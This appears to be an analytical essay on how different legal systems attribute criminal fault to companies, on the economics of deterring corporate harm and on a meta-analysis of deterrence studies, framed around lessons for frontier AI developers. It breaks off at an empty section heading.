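# Does corporate criminal liability make companies safer? The record from rail to medicines, and what it implies for frontier AI

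## How the law finds fault in a company when no single person is to blame

Corporate criminal liability lets a court convict a company of a crime, and not only the people who work for it. A company cannot go to prison, so the usual sentence is a fine, sometimes with a period of court supervision. The US Supreme Court approved such convictions in 1909, and English courts began to convict companies of crimes of dishonesty in 1944.

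Judges have struggled ever since with the fact that most serious crimes require *mens rea*, a guilty state of mind such as intent, knowledge, recklessness or gross negligence, and a company has no mind of its own. Many minor regulatory offences are strict liability offences, which need no guilty mind, so convicting a company of one is comparatively easy. For other offences, courts need a rule of attribution, which determines whose acts and thoughts count as the company's. Most such rules attribute one guilty person's guilt to the company. A few allow aggregate corporate fault, which a court finds by combining the acts, knowledge or failings of several people, or by judging the company's systems as a whole. Some legislatures turned to aggregate fault after fatal disasters, hoping that the threat of prosecution would make companies manage danger better.

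### One death, three employees

Suppose a company makes gas heaters. Its buyer knows that the newest burners give off extra carbon monoxide when they start in the cold. Its programmer knows that a software update mutes the carbon monoxide alarm for the first half hour, which she added because customers complained of false alarms. Its salesman knows that one customer is fitting the heaters in small, tightly sealed holiday cabins. None of them knows what the other two know. On a frosty night, a guest in one of the cabins switches on the heater, falls asleep and dies. The old burners would have been safe even in a sealed cabin, a working alarm would have woken the guest, and the fumes would have cleared in a draughty room.

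In this example, each employee acted reasonably on the one fact he or she had. Prosecutors are considering charging the company with manslaughter, which in most places requires recklessness or gross negligence, and with knowingly selling a dangerous appliance, an offence invented for illustration.

The heater company has a diffuse development pipeline, meaning that many teams each make a small choice and the harm comes from the combination. Developers of large AI models work in much the same way, with separate teams choosing the training data, the signals that reward a model during training, the safety tests and the terms of release. Those choices can interact to produce harmful behaviour even if each looked sensible to the team that made it.

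### Rules that start from one guilty person

American federal courts use *respondeat superior*, Latin for "let the master answer". Under this rule, a company is guilty of a crime that an employee commits within the scope of the job and partly for the company's benefit. The Supreme Court accepted the rule in a 1909 case about the New York Central railway, under a statute that already attributed employees' acts to their employer. According to Thomas, in *Corporate Criminal Law Is Too Broad—Worse, It's Too Narrow*, lower courts then applied it to crimes whose statutes had no such wording, and came to consider the benefit requirement met if the company could have gained something. The employee may be very junior and may have been disobeying orders, so a company that trained and supervised its staff well can still be convicted for one employee's crime.

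The heater company, however, is not guilty of either charge. No employee committed manslaughter or knew that the heater was dangerous, so there is no crime to attribute to the company. Thomas calls such cases dispersed wrongs, and he points out that the forbidden act, as well as the guilty mind, can be spread across several people. In his example, a board votes to buy a foreign official's business as a disguised bribe, and no director alone can pass a vote. The example illustrates the logic, but in practice prosecutors would probably charge the directors with conspiracy. His larger complaint is that organisations exist to combine many people's work into something none of them could have made alone. The rule therefore works worst for the wrongs most characteristic of companies. He expects the gap to grow as companies hand more decisions to machine learning, which makes it even harder to trace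 misconduct to one offender.

English law has traditionally been narrower. Under the identification doctrine, a company has a guilty mind only if someone who counts as its "directing mind and will" has one. *Progress or stagnation?* (Ma and Ryder, 2025) recounts the leading case, *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass*, which the House of Lords decided in 1971. In September 1969 a customer tried to buy washing powder that a Tesco shop advertised at 2s 11d, and had to pay 3s 11d. The discounted packets had run out, and an assistant had filled the shelf with full-price ones without telling the manager, who had recorded the special offers as "OK" without checking. The offence, a misleading price, needed no guilty mind, but a company had a defence if it had taken proper care and the mistake was the fault of "another person". The lower court treated the manager as part of Tesco because Tesco had delegated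 to him the job of obeying the law in that shop. The Lords reversed the conviction because a shop manager was not part of the company's directing mind and so counted as "another person".

A buyer, a programmer and a salesman are no more senior than Mr Clement, so the heater company escapes liability too. Prosecutors may not fare much better when a more senior person is involved. In 2018 an English court dismissed charges against the bank Barclays over payments to Qatari investors during the 2008 financial crisis. Prosecutors alleged that the chief executive knew of extra commissions hidden in separate service agreements, but the court held that he was not the bank's directing mind for those deals, because the board and its committees kept the final say. Ma and Ryder worry that this gives boards a reason not to supervise executives too directly, since a company can escape liability by showing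 that its board retained ultimate control. The manslaughter charge over the 1997 Southall rail crash failed under the same doctrine, and Parliament passed a separate corporate manslaughter Act in 2007.

### Adding up what employees know

American law has a rule that seems well suited to the heater case. Under the collective knowledge doctrine, a company knows the sum of what its employees know. Lawyers disagree about how much of the doctrine is still good law. The leading authority is *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987), decided by the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston.

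American banks had to report any cash transaction above $10,000 within fifteen days. Between May 1983 and July 1984, a customer named James McDonough visited the bank's Prudential branch thirty-one times with two to four cheques, each for less than $10,000. Each time, he handed the cheques together to a single teller and left with one bundle of cash worth more than $10,000. The bank reported none of these transactions until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena. Failing to report was a felony only if the bank acted "willfully" and as part of a pattern involving more than $100,000 in twelve months.

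Prosecutors charged McDonough, two former head tellers and the bank. The judge directed an acquittal on the conspiracy count, the tellers were found not guilty of aiding and abetting, and McDonough was acquitted on every charge. The jury convicted the bank on thirty-one counts.

The trial judge had given the jurors two ways to find that the bank knew its duty to report. The bank knew if any one employee knew, in the course of the job, that cheques presented together needed a report. The jurors could also treat the bank as an institution whose "knowledge is the sum of the knowledge of all of the employees", so that if employee A knew one part of the reporting requirement, B another and C a third, the bank knew all three. They could find willfulness if an employee had willfully failed to file a report, or if the failure came from "some flagrant organizational indifference". They were to judge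 that indifference from evidence such as the bank's efforts to teach its staff the law, its checks on whether they obeyed, and its response to information that reached it.

The appeals court rejected the bank's argument that these instructions let a jury convict it of a felony for running a poor communications network. The judges reasoned that large companies split their duties into small components, and that a company cannot plead innocence on the grounds that no single employee put the components together. They called the instruction "not only proper but necessary" and upheld all thirty-one convictions. The statute allowed a fine of up to $500,000 for each conviction, but the bank's actual fine was far below the combined maximum.

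The case supports aggregation less strongly than its fame suggests. A former teller testified that one of the head tellers knew McDonough's withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to file a report because he was "a good customer". The bank had also sent head tellers a memo about adding together a customer's transactions, and an auditor had discussed the duty with both tellers on trial. On that evidence, the jury could have convicted the bank through one employee, without combining what several employees knew, and the verdict does not show whether it did.

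Still, a court that accepts the doctrine in full would convict the heater company of knowingly selling a dangerous appliance, because what its employees separately knew about the burner, the alarm and the cabin adds up to that knowledge. It is uncertain how many courts would accept it. Covington's *How DOJ is rethinking corporate crime prosecution tactics* (2026), a law firm's review, finds that some courts, but by no means all, have endorsed pooled knowledge since 1987, and that courts have generally rejected collective intent. Thomas sees little reason to think that even pooled knowledge is still good law.

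Knowledge and intent are treated differently because facts known to different employees can together establish a further fact, even if nobody connects them, but separate purposes don't combine into a new one. If the buyer wants cheaper burners, the programmer wants fewer complaints and the salesman wants the order, those aims don't add up to a purpose of killing or deceiving anybody. A court that pooled intent would have to supply the missing purpose itself, and would turn a failure to pass on information into the gravest form of guilt, which is close to what the bank had complained of. Even the 1987 instruction did not go that far. It let jurors add up employees' knowledge, but they still had to find willfulness in one employee or flagrant indifference in the organisation.

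Manslaughter is harder still to prove against a company, as a real case similar to the invented one shows. In 2004 a resident of a nursing home in Acton, Massachusetts, died after her wheelchair went down the front stairs. She was not wearing a prescribed security bracelet, which would have set off an alarm and locked the front doors as she approached. Prosecutors charged the operator, Life Care Centers of America, with involuntary manslaughter and neglect. According to the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's 2010 judgment, they planned to combine the knowledge and actions of several employees, even if none was criminally liable alone. The court unanimously rejected this approach. According to a summary on JD Supra, a legal news service, the company could not be guilty of either crime through collective knowledge unless one of its employees was individually liable for it. The invented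 heater company would therefore not be guilty of manslaughter in Massachusetts. Ben Robbins of the New England Legal Foundation, quoted in WBUR's *Mass. High Court* (2010), welcomed the outcome because the prosecutors' theory would have allowed "criminal prosecution or conviction where nobody has committed a crime". That describes the theory fairly, but its supporters would answer that the company owed the resident care and that its failure to provide it was greater than any one employee's.

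### Britain's senior manager test

The British Parliament responded to *Tesco* and Barclays by widening the group of people whose crimes can make a company guilty. From 26 December 2023, section 196 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 made a company guilty of a listed economic crime, such as fraud or bribery, if a senior manager committed it while acting within their actual or apparent authority. A senior manager is anyone who plays a significant role in running, or deciding how to run, all or a substantial part of the organisation's activities. By February 2026 there had been no publicised case under the section, according to Clifford Chance's *Major changes to corporate criminal liability in the UK* (2026).

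Section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, repeals section 196 and applies the same test to every criminal offence in the United Kingdom, except where the conduct took place wholly abroad and would not have been an offence by the organisation itself. The identification doctrine survives as an alternative route to liability, according to a commentary on Mondaq. A manager does not need authority to commit crimes for the test to apply. According to the government's explanatory notes, quoted in Anthony Collins' *Liability for the acts of senior managers changes*, the act need only be of a type the manager had authority to do, as when a chief financial officer makes false statements about the company's finances.

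The extension matters for safety mainly because it covers gross negligence manslaughter. In an example from Chambers' *The Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a senior manager responsible for operational safety commits the offence in the course of that role, and the company is therefore guilty too. The heater company would still not be guilty, even if the buyer, the programmer and the salesman all ran large divisions, because none of them has committed a crime and section 250 does not allow their conduct to be combined into one. The result would change if the head of product safety had been grossly negligent in not having anyone compare what the three knew, but the fault would then lie with one person.

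Some criminal lawyers object that the senior manager test mixes two theories of liability. Under the vicarious theory, which American law uses, a company answers for an employee's crime because it employs him, whatever his rank. Under the identification theory, the company commits the crime itself, because the law treats the culprit as the company. That made some sense for directors, who hold the highest executive authority, but senior managers answer to people above them. If a divisional head bribes an official to win a contract, the company is now guilty of bribery even if its board had expressly forbidden it. It is hard to see why vicarious liability should stop at senior managers, or why identification should extend below the board.

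The boundary is also uncertain. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, thought that if a media company owned two newspapers, each could be a substantial part of its affairs. It is unclear whether the same holds for each title in a chain of local papers. The practical reply to these objections is that divisional heads make many of the important decisions in large companies, and the *Tesco* rule hardly ever covered them.

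A sharper complaint is that section 250 has no defence of reasonable procedures, so a company is exposed however good its compliance programme (Hargreaves, 2026, *Section 250*). Critics think this gives companies a perverse incentive to conceal what their senior managers have done. These critics prefer failure-to-prevent offences. A company commits one when a person associated with it offends, unless the company proves that it had reasonable procedures to stop such crimes. The current offences, listed in the Crown Prosecution Service's *Corporate Prosecutions*, cover bribery (2010), the facilitation of tax evasion (2017) and, since 1 September 2025, fraud. The fraud offence applies only to large organisations, those that meet at least two of three conditions: turnover above £36 million, a balance sheet above £18 million, or more than 250 employees. A company can be guilty even if it neither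 intended the crime nor knew of it, and the culprit can be an agent or contractor of any rank.

None of these offences covers a death, and each requires somebody to have committed an underlying crime, so the heater company is again not guilty. But the defence directs a court to the evidence that matters most in a case like this one, which is whether the company had any reasonable procedure for bringing together facts about one product. An offence of failing to prevent a death, triggered by the death itself instead of an employee's crime, would apply to the heater company.

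### Looking at the company as a whole

Under Part 2.5 of Australia's federal Criminal Code, prosecutors can prove a company's intention, knowledge or recklessness by showing that its corporate culture directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to the offence, or that it failed to maintain a culture requiring compliance with the law. For crimes of negligence, section 12.4 allows a court to find the company negligent even if no individual was, by considering the combined conduct of any number of its employees. The court can also treat the lack of adequate systems for passing on relevant information as evidence of negligence.

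The heater company would probably not be guilty under the culture provisions, since nothing suggests that it tolerated selling dangerous heaters. It could well be guilty on the basis of aggregated negligence, if its conduct as a whole fell so far below a reasonable standard that it deserved criminal punishment. A practical obstacle is that the Code governs federal offences, while Australian states prosecute most homicides under their own law. The culture provisions are also largely untested. By the early 2020s, only one prosecution based on them had gone to trial, and it was dismissed before the jury could decide. Australia's law reform commission has suggested repealing the part about failing to maintain a good culture, arguing that prosecutors should not have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that something did not exist.

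Canada's Parliament passed the most explicit rule in 2003, eleven years after an explosion at the Westray coal mine in Nova Scotia killed twenty-six miners. Section 22.1 of the Criminal Code, which applies to offences of negligence, requires prosecutors to prove two things. First, they must show that an offence was committed, and they can do this by combining the conduct of two or more representatives, a term that includes ordinary employees and contractors, as though one person had done it all. Second, they must show that the senior officer responsible for that part of the business, or the senior officers collectively, departed markedly from the standard of care that could reasonably be expected to prevent the offence.

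The first step is easily met for the heaters, because one person who fitted burners that she knew gave off carbon monoxide, muted the alarm and sold the result for use in sealed bedrooms would be grossly negligent by any standard. The company's guilt then depends on its senior officers. If the head of product development ran a launch process with no point at which purchasing, software and sales told each other what they had changed, a court could well find a marked departure, which would make the company guilty. If she ran a careful review that missed an obscure interaction, the company is not guilty. Of all these rules, Canada's is the best thought out for this example, because it pools the employees' conduct but still requires a serious failing in how the company was managed. This rule does not cover the charge of knowingly selling a dangerous appliance, because section 22.2 requires a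 guilty senior officer for crimes of that sort.

A newer theory, called systems intentionality, tries to fill that gap without adding up what individuals knew or intended. *Rethinking Corporate Groups* (Bant, 2025) says that corporations manifest their states of mind through their everyday systems of conduct, policies and practices. A system is a set of steps coordinated towards some end, so a company that runs one intends, at least in general terms, what the system does, and knows its main features. The rules a company follows in practice count for more than those in its manual. If a company runs a process for years that is bound to hurt people and never builds in a check, a court may treat that omission as part of the design too. The company can still argue that a harm was a genuine mistake, and good audits would support that argument.

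The theory has had one notable success in court, the High Court of Australia's *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024). A training college had removed two enrolment controls that protected students from known risks of exploitation, and the judges unanimously held that it had acted unconscionably, in breach of consumer law. Two of the seven, Justices Gordon and Edelman, separately used reasoning in line with the theory; Gordon wrote that corporations "'think' and act through systems". Bant argues that two more judges endorsed Gordon's analysis. Pursuit's *The game is up for corporate fraudsters*, a commentary from the University of Melbourne, predicted huge implications for nearly every kind of corporate wrongdoing, including through AI. That prediction goes well beyond what the case supports, because the case was civil and the company had deliberately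 removed its own safeguards.

The heater company also removed a safeguard, but only the programmer knew. The verdict depends on how the three jobs were connected. In a test case from the Law Commission, one manager knows that a customer will not pay a debt, the finance director knows that the company will fail without the money, and the chair, who knows neither fact, announces that the business is sound. Under simple aggregation, the company lied. Under systems intentionality, it probably did not, because the three were not taking part in a common process. The heater employees were taking part in one, since buying, programming and selling are stages in bringing one product to market. If the company habitually changed parts and software without anyone checking the combination, a court that adopted the theory could find it reckless, and perhaps more than reckless if other customers had already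 sent warnings. A single lapse in a sound process would look like a mistake.

### Directors, officers and settlements

A company is a separate legal person, so its guilt does not decide whether the people who run it are guilty. The bank in Boston was convicted alone. Sparke Helmore's *High Court of Australia rules on corporate systems unconscionability* reports that in the Australian case the college's chief executive was also liable, as an accessory knowingly concerned in the breach.

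Directors and officers can commit crimes themselves, and many British statutes also make them liable for the company's crimes. If a company commits certain offences with an officer's consent or connivance, or in some cases through an officer's neglect, the officer is guilty as well. According to the Crown Prosecution Service, prosecutors must first prove the company's offence, though they need not convict the company. A gap in the rules of attribution can therefore protect directors too. If the heater company has committed no crime, its directors cannot be derivatively liable for their neglect. American courts go further for certain public welfare offences. Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, which grew out of the *Dotterweich* and *Park* cases, they can convict an officer who had the power to prevent the offence, even without proof that the officer knew of it. Shareholders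 can also bring a civil oversight claim, known in Delaware as a *Caremark* claim, alleging that directors did not make a good-faith effort to monitor a central risk.

Many cases against large companies never reach a verdict. In a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors file charges but drop them later if the company pays and reforms, often supervised by an outside monitor. If the company breaks the terms, they can revive the case. In England a judge must approve the agreement, and only organisations accused of listed economic crimes qualify, so the heater company could not get one there. Prosecutors in the United States have far more freedom, but Thomas observes that their bargaining is still shaped by *respondeat superior*, the rule that makes a company liable for crimes its employees commit in their work. If the heater company's lawyers can show that no employee committed a crime, they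 have little reason to advise it to sign.

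## Why punishing a company might, or might not, change what its staff do

Suppose a court convicts the heater company and fines it. The fine cannot help the dead guest, so it is justified mainly as a deterrent, on the theory that companies will take more care if carelessness costs them more. But the buyer, the programmer and the salesman do not pay the fine. Whether it changes what they do depends on how the company passes the threat on to them, and economists have found several ways that can fail.

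### When a fine outweighs the gain

Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), a reprint of an essay from 1968, assumes that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what he could get by using his time and resources in some other way. For a company that cares only about money, the condition for deterrence is

p × F > G

where p is the chance of punishment, F is the penalty and G is the gain from the offence. A company that stands to gain $1 million, and has one chance in four of being caught and convicted, must face a fine of more than $4 million.

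In safety cases the gain is usually money saved, and p is small because most neglect never hurts anyone. Say a railway saves $5 million a year by skipping track repairs. The neglect raises the yearly chance of a fatal crash by two percentage points, and prosecutors win a conviction after half of such crashes. Each year of neglect therefore adds a 1% chance of a fine, so the fine has to exceed $500 million to outweigh the saving. Compensation and lost customers would add to the cost of a crash, so the fine could be smaller.

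But a company cannot pay more than it has. The American law professor John Coffee called this the deterrence trap. If an offence brings in $100 million and the chance of punishment is 10%, the penalty must exceed $1 billion to outweigh the gain. A company worth $500 million can lose only that much, so its expected loss is at most $50 million, half the gain. A larger fine would not deter it, so the law must either raise the chance of punishment above 20% or make the offence less profitable. Coffee (1981), in *No Soul to Damn*, thought the odds of punishment were typically low, because many victims of corporate crime never learn that anyone has harmed them. A fatal crash is much harder to miss, although proving fault may still be difficult.

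Even fines well below the ceiling fall first on shareholders, then perhaps on creditors, workers who lose their jobs and customers who pay higher prices. Judges know this, and Coffee argued that it makes them lenient. In the large price-fixing conspiracy among American makers of electrical equipment in the 1950s, the average corporate fine was $16,550. He proposed an equity fine, under which the company issues new shares to a fund for crime victims. The company keeps its cash, its managers' stock options lose value, and a hostile bidder could buy the fund's large block of shares. An equity fine also permits bigger penalties, since most companies are worth far more than the cash they hold. It does not remove the trap, because the company in the example still cannot hand over $1 billion in shares.

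### Ten teams, one penalty

The deterrence condition treats a company as a single decision-maker. Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) instead analyzes a group whose members produce a joint result, and it is the best formal model of a development process spread across many people.

Imagine a company with ten teams, each of which could spend $2 million on checks that would cut the expected harm to customers by $5 million. Together they would spend $20 million to prevent $50 million of harm. The law makes the company pay for the full harm, and the company divides the bill equally among the teams' budgets. A team that spends $2 million reduces its own expected share of the bill by only $0.5 million, so no team spends the money. Each then bears an extra $5 million in expected penalties, which it would have avoided if every team had spent the $2 million.

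Dividing the loss differently among the teams does not help. Management can see that harm has risen by $5 million but not which team skimped, so to discourage skimping it must take at least $2 million from every team. That comes to at least $20 million across the ten teams, but there is only a $5 million loss to divide. With two teams, equal shares would work, since each would lose $2.5 million. In the more general case, where members can vary their effort by small amounts, Holmström's theorem shows that even two people will not both choose the efficient level of effort if their shares always add up to exactly the joint result.

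The solution is to let the penalties add up to more than the loss. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004), a set of notes that fill in Holmström's proof, describes a scheme in which every member receives a fixed sum if the group reaches its target and nothing if it falls short. The ten teams might each get a bonus of $2.5 million if the product is as safe as all ten sets of checks would make it. A team that skimped would save $2 million but lose the $2.5 million bonus. However, a team that expects another to skimp has no reason to spend anything on checks, because it expects to lose the bonus anyway.

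Someone outside the teams has to set the target and withhold bonuses when teams miss it. In a company, that is top management, and a fine on the company gives management a reason to do it. A fine equal to the harm is enough, because the company saves $5 million for every $2 million that management gets a team to spend on checks. Lawmakers could try to influence the teams directly, but a team's tenth of the fine would exceed the cost of its checks only if the fine were more than four times the harm. A fine that large would bring back the deterrence trap.

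The company-wide penalty therefore works only if managers can observe either what each team does or how dangerous the finished product is. If they can see what each team does, they can order the checks. If they can't, they need a reliable measure of the danger, and the accident record is a poor one. A company with a 2% yearly chance of disaster will get through a decade unharmed about four times in five, while a company that has halved that risk will still have a disaster in roughly one decade in ten. Bonuses for avoiding disaster would mostly reward luck. Rasmusen (1987) showed in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* that group penalties also work less well when people dislike risk. He found that a "massacre" contract, which punishes everybody but one when results are poor, can succeed in more cases than any other scheme that shares out exactly what the team produces, though few employers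 would want to announce such a contract.

The heater company has a worse problem than the ten teams, each of which at least knows what its checks are worth. The programmer's muted alarm was close to harmless with the old burners, so nobody could have told her what harm it could do without knowing what the buyer had ordered. The valuable check was a comparison between departments, which was nobody's job. A fine could have helped only by persuading a manager to create that job. In *Criminally Bad Management*, Buell (2017) calls managers prime targets for incentives, even when they commit no crime themselves, because of their leverage over employees.

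Managers, however, have their own incentives. Coffee described head offices that demand, say, 15% more profit from a division and let its manager decide how to achieve it. A manager who has a 50% chance of being dismissed if he misses the target may think a crime with a 40% chance of detection is worth the risk, even if it is a bad risk for the company. Coffee believed that most corporate crime, including the worst safety violations, came from lower and middle managers in this position. If he was right, fining the company will achieve little unless the fine leads head office to change its targets.

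### The penalty for looking

A company that wants to obey the law has to look for its own faults. In *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, Arlen (1994) argued that holding companies strictly liable for their employees' offences, as *respondeat superior* does, can discourage them from looking.

Fining a company for its employees' offences can discourage it from monitoring them, as a numerical example in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) shows. Without monitoring, five employees break the law and the authorities have a one in five chance of detecting each offence, so the company expects to pay one fine. Monitoring deters two of the five, but it also produces records that investigators can demand, which raises the chance of detecting each remaining offence to one in two. The company now expects to pay one and a half fines, plus the cost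 of monitoring, so it is better off not monitoring. A larger fine does not help, because it raises the expected fines in the same proportion whether or not the company monitors. Hamdani and Klement, discussing the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, similarly argue that harsh penalties on professional firms might discourage monitoring inside them.

The problem does not affect every precaution. A better lock on a drug warehouse makes theft harder without creating evidence against the owner. Recording employees' telephone calls does create evidence, and American investigators built part of their case against the securities firm Princeton Newport on its own tapes.

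Arlen and Kraakman were mainly concerned with deliberate offences that employees hide. The authorities will hear of a train crash whether or not the company inspected the track beforehand. But an inspector's report of worn rails can make a conviction more likely, by showing that the company knew about them. The disincentive to inspect should therefore be strongest for offences that require knowledge or recklessness, especially if a court will add together what different employees knew. It should be weaker where failing to inspect counts as negligence.

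Companies have more reason to monitor if doing so reduces their fines. If a company that monitors properly pays no fine, it will monitor whenever that costs less than one expected fine. If its fines are halved instead, the one and a half fines it expects when it monitors cost as much as three-quarters of a full fine, so monitoring saves money only if it costs less than a quarter of a fine. Arlen and Kraakman prefer a reduction to complete immunity because a company that never pays for the harm it causes will sell too much of a dangerous product and has little reason to take precautions that no court would think to require.

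Reducing a company's penalty if it monitors its staff also makes its threats to them more believable. Employees may doubt that anyone listens to the recorded calls, but they have less reason to doubt it if the company would lose the reduction when nobody listens.

The weakness is that a court has to judge whether the monitoring was any good, and it is easier to verify that a company installed cameras than that someone watched the screen diligently. A company that wants the discount as cheaply as possible will buy what it can show to a judge, such as manuals, training certificates and signed checklists. If those are enough, its expected fine falls but the hazard does not, and the company may even take greater risks. Arlen and Kraakman accept that courts will make mistakes but think that even a badly drafted duty produces some monitoring, whereas strict liability may produce none. That seems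 right for companies that currently do nothing, but a company with a real safety programme could save money by replacing it with one that exists only on paper.

### Punishing people as well

The worst a company can usually do to a careless employee is dismiss him. Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, show why this may be too little. In their example, an accident does $500,000 of harm and has a 4% chance of happening if an employee is careless, but 1% if he takes care. The effort of taking care is equivalent to losing $2,000, which is worthwhile because it prevents $15,000 of expected harm. But if the company's severest sanction is to withhold his pay of about $32,000, taking care reduces his expected penalty by less than $1,000, so he doesn't bother. If the state fines him a further $100,000 after an accident, taking care reduces his expected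 penalties by about $4,000, so he does.

A bigger fine on the company would not have the same effect as punishing employees. The company already has good reason to want careful staff, but it cannot threaten them with a severe enough penalty. Polinsky and Shavell find that companies gain when the state can fine their employees, because the higher wages that cover this risk cost less than the accidents avoided. They recommend reducing the company's liability by whatever the employee pays, so that the two together equal the harm.

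Prison extends the threat to people who could never pay a large enough fine, and it avoids the deterrence trap. As Coffee noted, the executive usually receives only a small part of the company's gain, so a smaller expected punishment should deter him. Prosecuting both the company and the executive also has practical advantages, because the evidence overlaps and each defendant may offer testimony against the others. But an executive who thinks prison is three times as bad as dismissal may still break the law if he has a 25% chance of being convicted for it and more than a 75% chance of losing his job if he obeys the law.

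Individuals are hardest to punish where responsibility is most widely shared. In *The Prosecutor's Role Has Been Minimized*, an interview published by getAbstract, a company that summarises business books, Coffee said that decisions in huge enterprises are often so spread out that "it's hard to say that just one person made the decision". Prosecutors may then charge whoever signed the last form. Coffee warned that if the law pursued only individuals, large companies would sacrifice middle managers as scapegoats and go on making the same demands of their replacements. Personal liability can also make a company's records less reliable. An engineer who fears prosecution has reason to write memos that protect him rather than explain the danger, and an executive who can be convicted only if he knew of a danger has reason not to ask. The responsible corporate officer doctrine at least removes the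 executive's reason not to ask, because it does not require knowledge.

Lawmakers can avoid the search for a culprit by making someone responsible in advance. *Sharing the Fame but Taking the Blame* (Li and Schnedler, 2024) models a boss who sees only that a team has failed and is unwilling to punish anyone who may be innocent. The boss cannot credibly threaten the whole group, so nobody takes charge. Making one member responsible solves the problem only if the boss cannot blame the others, because otherwise it is again uncertain who will be blamed. That member must also be able to get the others to help. By the same logic, a law that makes the chief executive responsible for safety is more likely to work than one that lets the company appoint a safety officer with no budget.

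Innocent people will sometimes be convicted, and fear of that can make careful employees too cautious or drive them out of useful but risky work. Polinsky and Shavell count this as a drawback of punishing individuals.

Insurance and indemnity cause the opposite problem. If a company reimburses a manager for a fine, or buys insurance that does, the personal penalty becomes another penalty on the company. Polinsky and Shavell would allow this if the two liabilities together equal the harm, because employer and employee would then weigh the benefit of protecting the employee from financial risk against the harm from the employee taking less care. The argument is weaker for senior executives, who have considerable influence over the terms of their own indemnities. A company cannot serve an executive's prison sentence, so prison should deter executives more reliably than a fine.

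### What the theories predict

If criminal liability deters companies mainly by making it more expensive to break the law, safety should improve when the expected penalty rises, and most of all where convictions are likely. A law with an enormous maximum fine but hardly any convictions should do little. Becker reported that people with judicial experience commonly think changing the probability of punishment matters more than changing its severity.

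If free riding between teams is the main obstacle, punishment should most reduce dangers that managers can count in each unit, such as overdue track inspections. It should least reduce dangers that arise between departments, unless the company responds by giving someone the authority and information to examine the whole product. New safety targets for divisional managers would be a better sign that punishment is changing what staff do than a new code of conduct.

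If Arlen is right, companies should conduct fewer internal audits and report fewer near misses when liability becomes harsher and they get no credit for monitoring. Deaths are much harder to hide than minor injuries, so a fall in reported injuries with no fall in deaths would suggest that people had stopped reporting. If credit for monitoring mostly rewards paperwork, spending on compliance should rise while deaths stay the same.

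Personal liability should lead executives to shift money and attention to hazards before anyone is hurt. The threat of prison should affect them more than fines the company can reimburse. Convictions mainly of junior staff would suggest scapegoating, and difficulty filling safety posts, excessive caution.

A disaster can cause many of these changes without any prosecution, because managers are frightened and the company loses money and customers. An improvement after a conviction is therefore weak evidence that the conviction caused it. Comparing companies that face similar dangers under different laws gives better evidence.

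## What pooled and controlled studies find

Researchers have compared companies under different laws, punishments and inspection regimes hundreds of times, though seldom with strong designs. Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014) gathered these comparisons in *Corporate Crime Deterrence* for the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes systematic reviews of social policy. They searched databases and agency websites for 69 phrases, including "Sanction and Corporate Manslaughter", and found 265 eligible studies. They defined corporate crime as any conduct by a company or its staff that the law punishes, so price-fixing, pollution and unguarded machinery count.

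### What 265 studies add up to

The reviewers sorted the studies by the type of intervention, by whether the data described individuals, companies, regions or something else, and by whether the design was cross-sectional (comparing different companies at one time) or longitudinal (following the same companies over several years). Only 19 of the resulting 40 categories had enough data to calculate a mean effect.

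The table gives their results for cross-sectional studies of companies. Positive numbers mean less offending. A mean difference is the gap, in standard deviations, between two groups, such as inspected and uninspected companies. A correlation measures how closely two quantities, such as the number of inspections and the number of offences, vary together. The p-value is the chance of getting an average at least that far from zero if the intervention did nothing. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

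| Intervention | Measure | Effects pooled | Mean | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Mean difference | 5 | 0.021 | 0.054 |
| Punitive sanctions | Mean difference | 5 | 0.204 | 0.758 |
| Punitive sanctions | Correlation | 10 | 0.083 | 0.110 |
| Regulatory policy | Mean difference | 8 | 0.871 | below 0.001 |
| Regulatory policy | Correlation | 18 | −0.061 | 0.310 |
| Combined measures | Correlation | 6 | 0.114 | 0.029 |

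The reviewers calculated 25 average effects across companies, individuals and regions. Sixteen pointed towards deterrence and four were statistically significant. If the interventions did nothing, chance alone would produce about one significant result in 25 tests, so there is probably some real deterrence, but not much.

The effect of law is tiny, about a fiftieth of a standard deviation. Regional comparisons gave larger averages, but none was significant. The two longitudinal studies that the reviewers could pool gave −0.018, which is effectively zero. The modest effect of law therefore appears only in cross-sectional studies, which cannot show whether strict laws made companies behave or whether places with well-behaved companies found it easier to pass strict laws.

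Punitive sanctions, which include prosecutions, guilty verdicts, fines and jail, come closest to corporate criminal liability. A correlation of 0.083 means that punishment would explain less than 1% of the variation in offending, even if the whole relationship were causal. This does not prove that punishment fails, because the 95% confidence interval for the mean difference runs from −1.10 to 1.50, which is compatible with anything from a large rise in crime to a large fall. A later handbook chapter with the same title, *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (2021), relies heavily on a meta-analysis and concludes that new laws alone are ineffective, criminal sanctions work inconsistently, and fines work only in the short term and only when very high.

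Regulatory policy, which covers inspections, agency budgets and the number of regulatory staff, gave the oddest results. Studies that compared groups of companies found a large deterrent effect, but studies that used correlations found that more regulation went with slightly more offending. (The review's abstract states that no company-level effect was significant, but its results chapter contradicts this.) Simpson and colleagues speculate that regulation beyond some point provokes defiance. A simpler explanation is that companies with bad records attract more inspections, which makes the inspections look as if they caused the offences.

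Deterrence tended to look stronger in studies that were older, were not experimental, lacked statistical controls, or asked people about their own offending instead of using official records. One would expect this if poor methods produced part of the apparent effect.

The review also contains little evidence about safety. Environmental offences supplied 48% of its effect sizes and financial offences 30%. Workplace safety supplied 6.9% and consumer safety 0.6%, together about a dozen of the 159. None of the review's categories isolates a rule of attribution. "Law" means any statute that restricts corporate conduct, so a manslaughter Act that pools the failings of several employees would be grouped with an ordinary limit on emissions.

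### Why combined measures looked promising

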